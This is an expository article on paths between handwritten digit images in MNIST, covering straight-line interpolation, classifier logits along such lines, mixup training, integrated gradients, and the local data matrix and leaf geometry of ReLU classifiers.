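# Paths between images of different digits: straight interpolation, classifier-guided paths and generative interpolation

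## Digit images as points in space, and what makes an image between them valid

A path between two digit images is a continuous sequence of pictures that starts at one handwritten digit, say a 3, and ends at another, say an 8. Machine learning researchers build such paths to see what the intermediate pictures look like and how a trained classifier labels them. Some also hope to learn what structure the classifier has picked up in training. The simplest path fades one picture into the other. Others follow a classifier's gradients, the internal codes of an image generator, or a notion of distance learned from the data, and they pass through very different pictures. Comparing these paths requires some vocabulary and some care with the word "valid", which writers on the subject use for several different properties of an image.

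### An image as 784 numbers

Most of this work uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that LeCun, Cortes and Burges made in the 1990s and describe in *The MNIST Database*. American census employees and high-school students wrote the digits. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and no writer contributed to both sets. Each digit fits a box of 20 by 20 pixels inside a frame of 28 by 28, with its centre of mass at the centre of the frame. Pixel values run from 0 for blank background to 255 for full ink.

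A 28 × 28 digit image has 784 pixel values. Dividing each value by 255 and listing them all in a row gives a point in the cube [0,1]⁷⁸⁴. A path from image a to image b is a continuous function that assigns a point in this cube to each t from 0 to 1, with a at t = 0 and b at t = 1. A computer represents the path as a finite sequence of frames.

Images that a person would call digits fill only a tiny part of the cube. With 256 values per pixel, the cube holds 256⁷⁸⁴ distinct images, a number 1,889 digits long, and an image picked at random looks like grey static. Close to the data, plain pixel distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels) is informative. In the results that LeCun and colleagues list, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training images gets 95 percent or more of the test digits right. Between digits, where no training image is close,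 pixel distance still ranks the training images by closeness, but it doesn't indicate whether the picture is a digit at all.

### From pixels to class probabilities

A digit classifier turns the 784 pixel values into ten probabilities. A neural network first computes ten raw scores, s₀ to s₉, which are the logits. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉))

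Only the differences between logits matter here, since a constant added to all ten cancels out. If the top logit is 5 higher than each of the others, its class gets a probability of about 0.94, and if it is 10 higher, about 0.9996. The ten probabilities always sum to 1, so an ordinary classifier has no output that means "this is not a digit". The closest it can come is to give every class a probability of 0.1.

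The gradient of an output with respect to the input is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each of them the rate at which the output rises as that pixel gains ink. For a small step v, the change in the output is approximately the inner product of v with the gradient. A step along the gradient therefore raises the output fastest, and a step at right angles to it leaves the output unchanged to first order. For the logarithm of a class probability, differentiating the softmax gives

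∇log pᵢ = ∇sᵢ − (p₀∇s₀ + p₁∇s₁ + … + p₉∇s₉)

which is the gradient of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of all ten. When the classifier is nearly certain of class i, that average is almost equal to ∇sᵢ and the difference shrinks towards zero. The log-probability of the winning class then offers almost no slope to follow.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are ReLU networks. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the logits are an affine function of the input, Vx + c, where the matrix V and vector c are fixed. The inputs that share a pattern make up a linear region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes each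 region as an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, which makes it a convex polytope. Inside a region, the gradient of each logit is constant and equals a row of V. At a border, some unit switches on or off, and the gradient can jump. *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (Tron and Fioresi, 2024) uses a small network trained on MNIST that has 58,624 ReLU units, so each of its regions is an intersection of 58,624 half-spaces.

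### The manifold hypothesis

According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Intuitively, a written 3 can vary in slant, width, stroke thickness and a handful of other ways, and each of these adds one dimension to the surface. Many researchers credit this low dimension with part of the success of deep learning, but *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) notes that researchers still debate whether the hypothesis is true.

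The distances from a point to its nearest neighbours can be used to estimate a set's dimension, because in a d-dimensional set the number of neighbours within a small radius r grows roughly like r to the power d. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites earlier work that puts MNIST between 7 and 13. It also cites an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, that reconstructed images accurately from only five numbers each. These figures are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators on 6,742 images of the digit 1. Six gave values between about 8 and 13, one gave 15 and one gave 85. Schulte and Rügamer show that two popular estimators underestimate the dimension, and that the error grows as the true dimension rises. The error is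 probably modest at the dimensions that seem plausible for digits, and even 85 is far below the 784 dimensions of the full pixel space.

Whether the surface is in one piece matters more for paths. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that it consists of separate pieces. They suggest that one can probably deform any 2 into any other 2 through images that are all 2s, but that a path from a 2 to an 8 is likely to pass through images that are neither.

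Their test relies on generative models that turn random codes into images through a continuous function. A continuous function maps a connected set of codes to a connected set of images, so a single model of all ten digits must produce some images in any gaps between the digits. Ten models, one per digit, can avoid this. On FID, a standard score of sample quality where lower is better, the single model scored 19.1 and the ten models scored 13.5 with the same amount of computation. Ten models trained on random groupings of the images scored 23.7, so the extra parameters do not explain the improvement.

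This evidence is indirect. One class is less varied than ten, so it is easier to imitate whether or not gaps separate the classes, and the random groupings do not control for that. But if the 2s and the 8s do lie on separate pieces of the data, every path between them passes outside the data at some point, whatever method produced it.

### Three meanings of "valid"

An intermediate image may be called valid because it is *readable*, meaning that a person recognises a digit in it; *likely*, meaning that the process behind the dataset would produce images like it with reasonable probability; or *confidently classified*, meaning that one softmax probability is close to 1. Writers do not always separate these meanings. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) equates valid images with points on the data manifold and also describes those points as structured and coherent, which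 combines likely with readable. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, use "valid" for images from the dataset and, in effect, for any image free of noise.

Finding out whether an image is readable requires asking people, and their answers depend on the question. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people on 19,943 synthetic digits generated to lie near the boundaries between a classifier's classes. People's answers clearly varied on more than half of the images. One person can see a 3 where another sees a 5, so readability is a matter of degree. However, participants had to choose a digit from 0 to 9 and could not answer that the image showed no digit. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026)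 had annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits in turn, so they could reject all ten.

It is harder to establish whether an image is likely, because nobody knows the true distribution. Researchers instead use the density that a generative model assigns to the image, or its distance to the nearest training image. These substitutes are imperfect. Hein and colleagues point to work in which generative models assigned high densities to inputs quite unlike their training data. Likelihood also depends on the dataset. A clear 3 in the corner of the frame is readable, but it has almost no probability under MNIST, whose makers centred every digit.

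Confidence is the easiest of the three to check, since it takes one run of the classifier, but it is a poor guide to the other two. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network, scaling up almost any input far enough brings its probability for some class arbitrarily close to 1. This follows from the affine formula. Once the input is scaled far enough, it stays in one linear region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the scale, and softmax turns a large gap into a probability near 1. The theorem does not directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values stop at 1. But it does show that softmax confidence cannot be read as a measure of closeness to the data.

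In an experiment on MNIST, Grementieri and Fioresi produced an image that is valid in one sense but not in others. They moved a test image in small steps along a random direction, after removing from each step any component in the response directions, the directions in which the classifier's output changes to first order. (They obtain these from the local data matrix, which is built from the input gradients.) The digit disappeared into noise, but the classifier kept giving a high probability to the original class because every step avoided the directions that would have changed its output. The last image is confidently classified but unreadable, and it is also extremely unlikely as an MNIST image, since MNIST contains no static.

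People and classifiers also disagree about images between digits. The makers of the Ambiguous-MNIST dataset blended the codes of two digits in a generative model, then sampled each label at random in proportion to a classifier's probabilities. When Pavlovic and colleagues re-annotated part of the dataset, the annotators' majority answer differed from the original label on about 33 percent of the images, compared with about 3 percent for MNIST. Part of the 33 percent may be due to chance because the original labels were sampled at random.

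### What each kind of path keeps fixed

If every path from a 2 to an 8 includes at least one unlikely image, a method has to preserve something other than likelihood. The main kinds of path differ in what they preserve and in the model they need.

- Straight interpolation mixes the images pixel by pixel as (1−t)a + tb, keeps to a single direction from start to finish, and needs no model.
- A horizontal path needs a classifier and moves only in its response directions, with no movement at all in the directions orthogonal to them.
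- A fixed-answer path also needs a classifier, and keeps its confidence in one chosen class constant while the picture changes.
- Latent interpolation needs a generative model, whose decoder turns each blend of the two images' codes into a picture, so that every frame is one the model can produce.
- A data-metric path keeps only its two endpoints fixed and takes a locally shortest route between them, under a measure of length learned from the data.

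### What digits make easy, and what they leave out

Grementieri and Fioresi chose MNIST because it is "easily interpretable". Judging the frames takes no expertise, and because each image has only 784 coordinates, computing gradients at thousands of successive steps takes little computation. People recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), but this is truer of the majority verdict than of individual readers. At least some annotators differed on about 40 percent of the MNIST images that Pavlovic and colleagues re-annotated, though the annotation format made it easy to record a doubt.

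Results on MNIST may not generalize to other images. The same textbook reports that researchers widely consider MNIST too easy for present-day work, and the list kept by LeCun and colleagues includes a committee of networks with an error rate of 0.23 percent. A typical ImageNet photograph has 150,528 coordinates as a classifier's input, and it contains clutter, occlusion and a background. MNIST digits have none of these, and they share a centred frame, so a path between two of them never has to reconcile two scenes. Grementieri and Fioresi cite a finding by Ansuini and colleagues that networks trained on MNIST behave very differently from networks trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Pavlovic and colleagues also warn against applying their results to natural images. However, Wei and colleagues ran their procedure on both digits and natural images, and found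 it harder to make people disagree about a digit.

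## Drawing the straight line and reading the classifier along it

On the straight line between digit images a and b, the frame at t is

x(t) = (1−t)a + tb

Every pixel moves at constant speed from its value in image a to its value in image b, so all pixel values stay within the legal range. Computing eleven evenly spaced frames takes fewer than 20,000 multiplications, and anyone who starts from the same two images gets the same frames. Drawing the frames requires no model, so researchers can run several classifiers on identical frames and attribute any difference in the outputs to the classifiers.

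### Why the midpoint is a double exposure

At t = 0.5 each pixel is the average of its values in the two images. A pixel with full ink in both images keeps full ink, and a pixel with ink in only one of them has half as much. A centred 1 runs through the hole of a centred 0 and barely overlaps its stroke, so their midpoint shows a faint 1 inside a faint 0.

A row of six pixels shows how averaging two images differs from moving a stroke. In the table, 1 means full ink. Images a and b have the same two-pixel-wide stroke, but it is farther right in b.

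| Shift | Image a | Image b | Average of a and b | Stroke moved halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | ½ 1 ½ 0 0 0 | ½ 1 ½ 0 0 0 |
| 2 pixels | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | ½ ½ ½ ½ 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 pixels | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | ½ ½ 0 0 ½ ½ | 0 0 1 1 0 0 |

For a shift of one pixel, the average and the moved stroke are identical, because a half-covered pixel gets half the ink. For a shift of two pixels, the average is a wide grey smear. For a shift of four, it is a pair of faint strokes with a gap where the moved stroke would be.

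The straight line is the shortest path in pixel distance, and it never passes through the moved stroke because that would be a detour. In the last row, a and b differ by 1 at four pixels, so they are √4 = 2 apart. The moved stroke is also 2 away from each of them, so any path through it has a length of at least 4, twice the length of the straight line.

Oring, Yakhini and Hel-Or (2020), in *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space*, call the fade a cross-dissolve and illustrate it with pictures of a pole casting a shadow, in which only the position of the light varies. Between two such pictures one would expect a single shadow at an intermediate angle, but the pixel average has two weak shadows at the original angles. The effect also occurs between images of the same digit. Bamberger, Gosztolai and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric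 Modeling of Distributions*, report "ghost" features on lines between such pairs in MNIST.

Fetaya and colleagues found that some generative models assigned a higher likelihood to a blend of two CIFAR-10 photographs than to either original, even though such a double exposure is an unlikely image. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) repeated the test on 500 pairs with a different kind of model, and the likelihood generally dipped between the two originals.

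### How the logits move along the line

Suppose that a and b lie in the same linear region of a ReLU network. Regions are convex, so the whole line lies in it too, and the affine formula for the logits gives

s(x(t)) = (1−t)s(a) + t s(b)

Plotted against t, each logit is a straight line, and its two end values fix everything in between.

This can make a third class the most probable near the midpoint. Suppose a is an image of a 1 and b is an image of a 5. The logits for the classes 1, 5 and 8 are (10, 0, 6) at a and (0, 10, 6) at b, and the logits for the other seven classes are far lower. At both ends, the correct class has a probability of about 0.98 and the 8 has about 0.02. At the midpoint, the logits are (5, 5, 6), and the probability of an 8 is e⁶ / (e⁵ + e⁵ + e⁶), or about 0.58. The 8 is the most probable class between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6.

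The logit for 8 is the same as it was at both ends, where it was second highest. It is now the highest because the logits of the two end classes have each dropped to their average of 5. The calculation doesn't use the midpoint's appearance, so an answer of "8" in the middle of a line is weak evidence that the frame looks like an 8.

Within a single region, each class can have the highest score on at most one stretch of the line, because the scores change linearly there and the difference between two linear scores changes sign at most once. If the classifier predicts 1, 8, 1, 5 along the line, the line must have crossed a border between regions, since 1 appears on two separate stretches.

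In practice a line crosses a great many borders. Each logit is then a continuous chain of straight pieces that can bend at each border, but doesn't always. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that if a whole layer is off, neighbouring regions can share the same affine function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds all the pieces. Along the line, the input to each first-layer unit is affine in t, so one linear equation gives the value of t, if any, at which the unit switches. These values cut the line into pieces. Within each piece the first layer's output is again affine in t, so the algorithm repeats this step for the next layer.

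Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a line from a test image to a black image had roughly 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average in three networks trained on CIFAR-10, so eleven frames sample very few of them. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a longer stretch of "weak left" that a plot from sampled points had missed.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured how sharply the logits bend, which the number of pieces does not show. They used short lines from an image to an adversarial version of it (a copy with a tiny change that flips the classifier's answer). The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250 percent on average. The logits bend more along these lines than along random ones, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for a line between two digits. Even so, any method that takes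 the gradient at one image and follows it for some distance may be inaccurate. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input.

### What classifiers answer between two classes

Third answers occur in trained networks as well as in worked examples. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) blended random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images at various ratios and counted a "miss" whenever the predicted class belonged to neither image. They found that a network trained in the ordinary way missed more often, and had larger input gradients between training images, than a network with the same architecture trained on blends.

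*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures how classifiers that identify people divide their probability on a blend of two people. An ordinary classifier gave the two source identities a combined probability of 0.68, leaving about a third for people not in the image. Its probabilities also matched the mixing ratio poorly, with a KL divergence of 2.23 (zero is a perfect match). A classifier trained with label smoothing, which softens the training labels, gave the pair only 0.44 but had a lower divergence of 0.84. The probability given to other people therefore can't fully explain the ordinary classifier's 2.23. That classifier probably tends to strongly favor one of the two people when the blend is closer to even.

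Neither experiment used digits, so an MNIST classifier may behave better or worse. *Neural Expansion* (2026) shows that the prediction can also change several times along a line between two images of the same class.

### Mixup: training on the blends

Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup, which trains a classifier on points along the straight line between two images. For each pair of training images, it draws a ratio λ at random, blends the images as λa + (1−λ)b, and blends the labels in the same proportion. An even blend of a 1 and a 5 gets the label "half 1, half 5". This trains the network to change its probabilities linearly as one image is blended into the other. Mixup cut the error of one standard network on CIFAR-10 from 5.6 to 4.2 percent, and that of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 23.6 to 22.1 percent. Blending only images of the same class did not bring these gains.

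Mixup training rewards a classifier for changing its output smoothly along the straight line between two images, so a smooth change from 1 to 5 reflects the training and is not evidence about the digits. In *Confidently Wrong*, the mixup classifier gave the two source identities 0.71 of the probability, hardly more than the ordinary classifier did, but its mismatch with the mixing ratio was lower, at 0.61.

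The blended label is wrong when the blend looks like a digit other than the two being mixed. In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) show equal blends of a 1 and a 5 that resemble a handwritten 8. They call this manifold intrusion. Strictly, the term means that the blend coincides with a real image of another class. No classifier can then fit both labels, so training produces a compromise between them.

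On MNIST, Guo and colleagues' network had an error of 0.52 percent without mixup and 0.57 percent with it. Their remedy, AdaMixUp, lowered the error to 0.49 percent. It adds one network that chooses the mixing ratios and another that learns to tell blends from real images. With 10,000 test images, these figures correspond to 52, 57 and 49 mistakes, so the results differ by at most eight images. AdaMixUp's advantage over mixup was larger on harder data, such as photographed house numbers, where its error was 3.12 percent compared with 3.80 percent for mixup.

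AdaMixUp's results on MNIST suggest that strict intrusion is rare among digits. The mixing ratios it learned averaged almost exactly one half, and its second network distinguished blends from real digits with almost no error, probably because the blends have half-strength strokes. A person may still read a blend's shape as an 8, so a blend can resemble a third digit without passing for an MNIST image of that digit.

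Intrusion seems to do damage more often when the input space is crowded. In *GenLabel* (2022), Sohn, Shang and colleagues use a looser test, in which a blend intrudes if its nearest training example belongs to neither source class. They removed such blends from mixup training on 38 datasets with at most 20 features each. Accuracy rose by more than one percentage point on 24 of them and stayed within one point on the rest. Images have far more coordinates, and *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) suggests that blends of images mostly fall in the empty space between classes. Its evidence is that five mixing methods all kept blends about equally far from the other classes on CIFAR-100, with average distances of 0.45 to 0.47. This fits the suggestion but doesn't settle it, since the distances are measured in a network's internal features and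 all five methods could share the same problem. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that mixup minimises the ordinary training error under mild conditions, but also constructs a case in which it fails to.

Recent papers report both problems with blended labels and further benefits of mixup. *inversedMixup* (2026) blends the internal codes of sentences, turns the results back into text, and asks a language model whether the blended label suits the new sentence. In a sample of 100, unsuitable labels became rarer as one source dominated the blend more. The paper separates cases where the right label belongs to one of the two sources from cases where it is a third class, a distinction that would be just as useful for digits. In seven of the eight settings in *Confidently Wrong*, mixup gave the best protection against attacks that reconstruct training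 images from a classifier. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses mixup to train small networks to copy larger ones. It finds that the small networks whose outputs are more linear between images also cope better with corrupted images, with the largest gain for smooth corruptions. When a corruption severely degrades fine detail, the mixup-trained networks do worse than the baseline.

### Integrated gradients: summing along the line

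A second use of the straight line is to explain a single prediction. Integrated gradients assigns each pixel a share of the change in some output F, such as one logit, between a reference image a and the image b to be explained. The share of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x(t)) dt

or the change in the pixel times the average slope of F with respect to that pixel along the line. The shares of all the pixels add up to F(b) − F(a), a property called completeness. The usual reference is a black image, which for MNIST means a blank one, and the frames are then paler copies of a single digit. With another digit as the reference, they are double exposures.

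Completeness can hold even when the midpoints are strange. In the example with the 1, the 5 and the 8, the logit for 8 is 6 at both ends, so the shares for that logit add up to zero, even though 8 has the highest logit along the middle fifth of the line. Completeness also holds for any smooth path between the same two images, so it cannot show which path gives the better explanation.

Numerical error is also a problem, because software normally approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the exact value from the pieces that ExactLine finds and compared it with the approximation at the recommended number of points. The mean relative error on their three CIFAR-10 networks was between 24 and 45 percent. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step (the trapezoidal rule) helped. On the smallest network, it needed about 92 points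 to come within 5 percent of the exact value, compared with about 137 for the usual sum.

More points don't help if the line runs through the wrong images. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, note that it can cross areas where the gradients are erratic, and that the output often changes quickly over a short stretch and then levels off, so that most of the sampled points add little but noise. Several methods therefore take another path:

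- Guided Integrated Gradients moves first along the pixels to which the output is least sensitive.
- Blur Integrated Gradients blurs the image step by step instead of fading it.
- Manifold Integrated Gradients follows a geodesic on the data manifold, as a generative model estimates it. According to *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the purpose is to keep the explanation within the distribution of the data.
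- Geodesic Integrated Gradients, from *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), takes its measure of length from the classifier, so that stretches with steep gradients count as long and the path tends to go around them.

FRInGe, the method of Martino and Tschiatschek, first defines a path through the class probabilities. The path runs from the classifier's prediction for the image to the uniform distribution, in which every class has the same probability. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a point on a sphere, and the path follows the great circle between the points for these two distributions. FRInGe then changes the image in small steps so that the prediction follows this path.

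Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten earlier methods on ImageNet photographs and six networks. One of their tests restores a blurred picture pixel by pixel, in the order of the pixels' shares, and checks whether the sizes of the shares match the gains in confidence. FRInGe had the best average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for the straight line and 0.577 for the blurring path. When only the order of the pixels counted, the blurring path scored 0.563, against 0.492 for FRInGe and 0.415 for the straight line. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that a test based on blurring favours a path based on blurring. Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients, which uses a more elaborate path that pushes each frame towards directions that matter for the classification, scored 0.426 on the first test, slightly below the straight line.

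FRInGe shows two drawbacks of steering a path with a classifier. Without an added penalty on rough changes, the steps left speckle on the image. The plan also fixes only the final probabilities, so setting "certainly an 8" as the target would not bring the path to a particular 8 chosen in advance.

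## Computing the directions in which the classifier's answer changes

Computing a path that follows a classifier requires knowing, at every frame, which small changes to the picture alter the ten class probabilities. At most nine independent directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space change these probabilities to first order, which leaves at least 775 that do not. Grementieri and Fioresi find the directions that change the output with a single matrix. They also prove that in a ReLU network these directions at neighbouring points fit together into surfaces.

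### The local data matrix

Statisticians use the Fisher information matrix to measure how sensitively a model's predicted probabilities depend on its parameters. Grementieri and Fioresi keep the formula but differentiate with respect to the pixels instead of the network's weights. Writing gᵢ for the gradient ∇log pᵢ at image x, the local data matrix is

G = E[∇log p (∇log p)ᵀ] = p₀g₀g₀ᵀ + p₁g₁g₁ᵀ + … + p₉g₉g₉ᵀ

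Each product gᵢgᵢᵀ is a 784 × 784 matrix. The expectation is over labels drawn from the classifier's output distribution at x. Computing G doesn't require the correct label, so G is defined for any image, even random noise.

For a small step v, the definition gives

vᵀGv = p₀(g₀·v)² + p₁(g₁·v)² + … + p₉(g₉·v)²

This sum of squares is never negative, and because softmax probabilities are always positive, it is zero only if every log-probability has zero slope along v. G therefore sends exactly the kernel directions to zero. The response directions are those at right angles to every kernel direction, and the ten gradients gᵢ span them.

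A second formula separates what the logits contribute from what softmax contributes. Let J be the 10 × 784 matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits, p the column of ten probabilities, P the diagonal matrix with the same probabilities on its diagonal, and eᵢ the column with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. In this notation, the softmax gradient formula becomes gᵢ = Jᵀ(eᵢ − p). Substituting this into the definition puts the following sum between Jᵀ and J:

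Σ pᵢ(eᵢ − p)(eᵢ − p)ᵀ = P − ppᵀ − ppᵀ + ppᵀ = P − ppᵀ

and therefore

G = Jᵀ(P − ppᵀ)J

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matrix to estimate how vulnerable a classifier is to adversarial changes. It interprets G as the covariance matrix of the gradient of a class's logit, where the class is drawn at random with the classifier's probabilities. If all ten logits rise at the same rate along v, the slope has zero variance across classes and the classifier's probabilities don't change.

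### Why there are at most nine directions

The rank of G is the number of independent response directions. Tron and Fioresi show that, when all ten probabilities are positive, P − ppᵀ sends a vector to zero only if the vector's ten entries are equal. P − ppᵀ therefore has rank 9, and because it is a factor of G, the rank of G is at most 9. For C classes the limit is C − 1, so an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes has at most 999 independent response directions.

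The rank falls below the limit only for special arrangements of the logit gradients. Whatever the probabilities are, P − ppᵀ maps onto the space of all vectors whose entries sum to zero, so the response directions are always the span of the differences ∇sᵢ − ∇sⱼ between logit gradients. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by replacing P − ppᵀ with a constant matrix. The classifier's confidence affects how strongly its output responds to a step, but not which directions it responds to.

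Nobody needs to store G, which has 614,656 entries for MNIST and about 22.7 billion for ImageNet. Ten passes of automatic differentiation, one per logit, give J. G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 10 × 10 matrix with entries √(pᵢpⱼ) gᵢ·gⱼ, a shortcut that Zhang and colleagues use for large networks. Projecting a proposed step onto the span of the gradients gives its response part, and subtracting that part from the step gives its kernel part.

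### G and the change in the output

The KL divergence between two sets of probabilities p and q is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). For a small step δ,

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+δ)) = ½ δᵀGδ + terms of third order and higher

Zhang and colleagues derive this from a Taylor expansion. The first-order term is −Σᵢ pᵢgᵢ·δ = −Σᵢ ∇pᵢ·δ, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The second-order term has the usual factor of ½.

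Grementieri and Fioresi omit the factor of ½ from the formula. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) includes it in the corresponding expansion for small changes to a network's weights. The error does not affect the rank, the kernel or anything else about the directions, but it makes the predicted divergence twice the true one. Steps sized from the printed formula to produce a fixed divergence are therefore too short by a factor of √2.

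In a ReLU network, a kernel step leaves the probabilities exactly the same as long as it stays within one linear region, even though the formula is only an approximation. This is because every difference between two logits is affine in that region and has zero slope along a kernel direction.

### A network small enough to do by hand

Consider a classifier with three inputs, three classes and a single ReLU unit, whose logits are

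s = (x₁ + relu(x₂ + x₃), x₂, 0)

At the point (0, −1, 0) the unit receives −1 and is off. The logits are (0, −1, 0) and the probabilities are about (0.42, 0.16, 0.42). The logit gradients are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and multiplying out Jᵀ(P − ppᵀ)J gives this matrix:

| G | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.244 | −0.066 | 0 |
| x₂ | −0.066 | 0.131 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are about 0.274, 0.101 and 0, so its rank is 2, the maximum for three classes. The response directions span the plane of x₁ and x₂, and x₃ is the kernel direction. Raising x₃ from 0 to 0.9 doesn't change any of the three probabilities. Beyond x₃ = 1, the unit switches on and x₃ starts to affect them.

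The example also confirms the factor ½. Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.00123. The formula predicts 0.00122 with the ½ and 0.00244 without it.

The point (10, −1, 0) is in the same linear region, and the first class has a probability of 0.99994 there. The two nonzero eigenvalues are about 0.00007 and 0.00001, thousands of times smaller than before, but the response directions still span the same plane. Small eigenvalues are easy to mistake for missing directions, including in some of the experiments below.

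### When planes join up into surfaces

In differential geometry, a distribution is a rule that assigns a subspace of directions to every point, and is unrelated to a probability distribution. The response directions form a distribution because they span a subspace of up to nine dimensions at each image x. A distribution is integrable if every point lies on a surface whose tangent space at each of its points is the subspace assigned there. These surfaces are called leaves, and together they fill the whole space without crossing.

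Grementieri and Fioresi illustrate this in three dimensions. They assign to each point other than the origin the plane through that point perpendicular to the line joining it to the origin. These planes are tangent to the spheres centered at the origin, so the spheres are the leaves, and a path that always moves along the plane assigned to its current point stays on one sphere.

Planes do not always fit together into surfaces. Suppose the plane of permitted directions at each point is spanned by X = (1, 0, 0) and Y = (0, 1, x₁), so that Y tilts upward as x₁ grows. A path starts at the origin and moves 0.1 along X, 0.1 along Y, 0.1 back along X and 0.1 back along Y. If a surface were tangent to these planes, the path would return to the origin. Instead it ends directly above it, at (0, 0, 0.01), although the plane at the origin does not contain the vertical direction. Similarly, a car cannot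 roll sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by alternating between steering and driving.

The Lie bracket measures the gap in such a loop. For two vector fields X and Y, the bracket [X, Y] is the rate of change of Y along X minus the rate of change of X along Y. A small loop with sides of length ε misses its starting point by about ε²[X, Y]. In the example, the bracket is (0, 0, 1), which lies outside the permitted plane. A distribution is involutive if the brackets of all permitted fields are also permitted. By Frobenius' theorem, a smooth distribution of constant dimension is integrable if and only if it is involutive, so we can check for surfaces by differentiating vector fields.

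### Why ReLU networks have leaves

Theorem 3.1 of Grementieri and Fioresi applies this to classifiers. If a deep ReLU network ends in softmax and G has constant rank, then through a point x there is a surface whose tangent space at each of its points z is the space of response directions at z.

The proof computes the bracket of two gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, which involves the second derivatives of log pᵢ and log pⱼ. In general these include the second derivatives of the logits, which can add components to the bracket in any direction. Inside a linear region the logits are affine, so their second derivatives are zero and the matrix of second derivatives of log pᵢ is −G for every class. The bracket is then G(gⱼ − gᵢ). Multiplying any vector by G gives a response direction, so the distribution is involutive and the surface exists by Frobenius' theorem.

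There is a simpler reason the leaves fit together, which follows from the observation by Novelli and colleagues that the probabilities drop out. Inside a linear region, J and the differences between its rows are constant, so every point has the same response directions. Each leaf is then a piece of a plane with up to nine dimensions, and the leaves in one region are parallel, so we can see that they fit together without computing a bracket. The assumption of constant rank also holds automatically, because neither J nor the space onto which P − ppᵀ maps changes within a region.

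This makes the theorem easier to believe but less informative about digits. It holds for ReLU networks with random weights as well as trained ones, so the existence of leaves is no evidence that training has found any structure in the data. Any such evidence has to come from where the images lie relative to the leaves. The flat description also holds only within each region. At the edges, the response directions can jump, as Novelli and colleagues prove for almost all choices of weights.

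Grementieri and Fioresi note that the analogous distribution in weight space is not involutive. This is expected because a deep network multiplies the weights of successive layers together. Even with a fixed pattern of on and off units, the logits are therefore not affine in all the weights at once.

### A test with other activation functions

Tron and Fioresi tested involutivity numerically at 100 random points in the cube of possible images, using MNIST networks with three kinds of unit: ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). At each point they counted the dimensions that the gradients spanned, added all the brackets of pairs of gradients, and counted again.

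| Activation | Response directions | With brackets added |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 9 |
| GELU | 9 | 44.84 (average) |
| Sigmoid | 9 | 45 |

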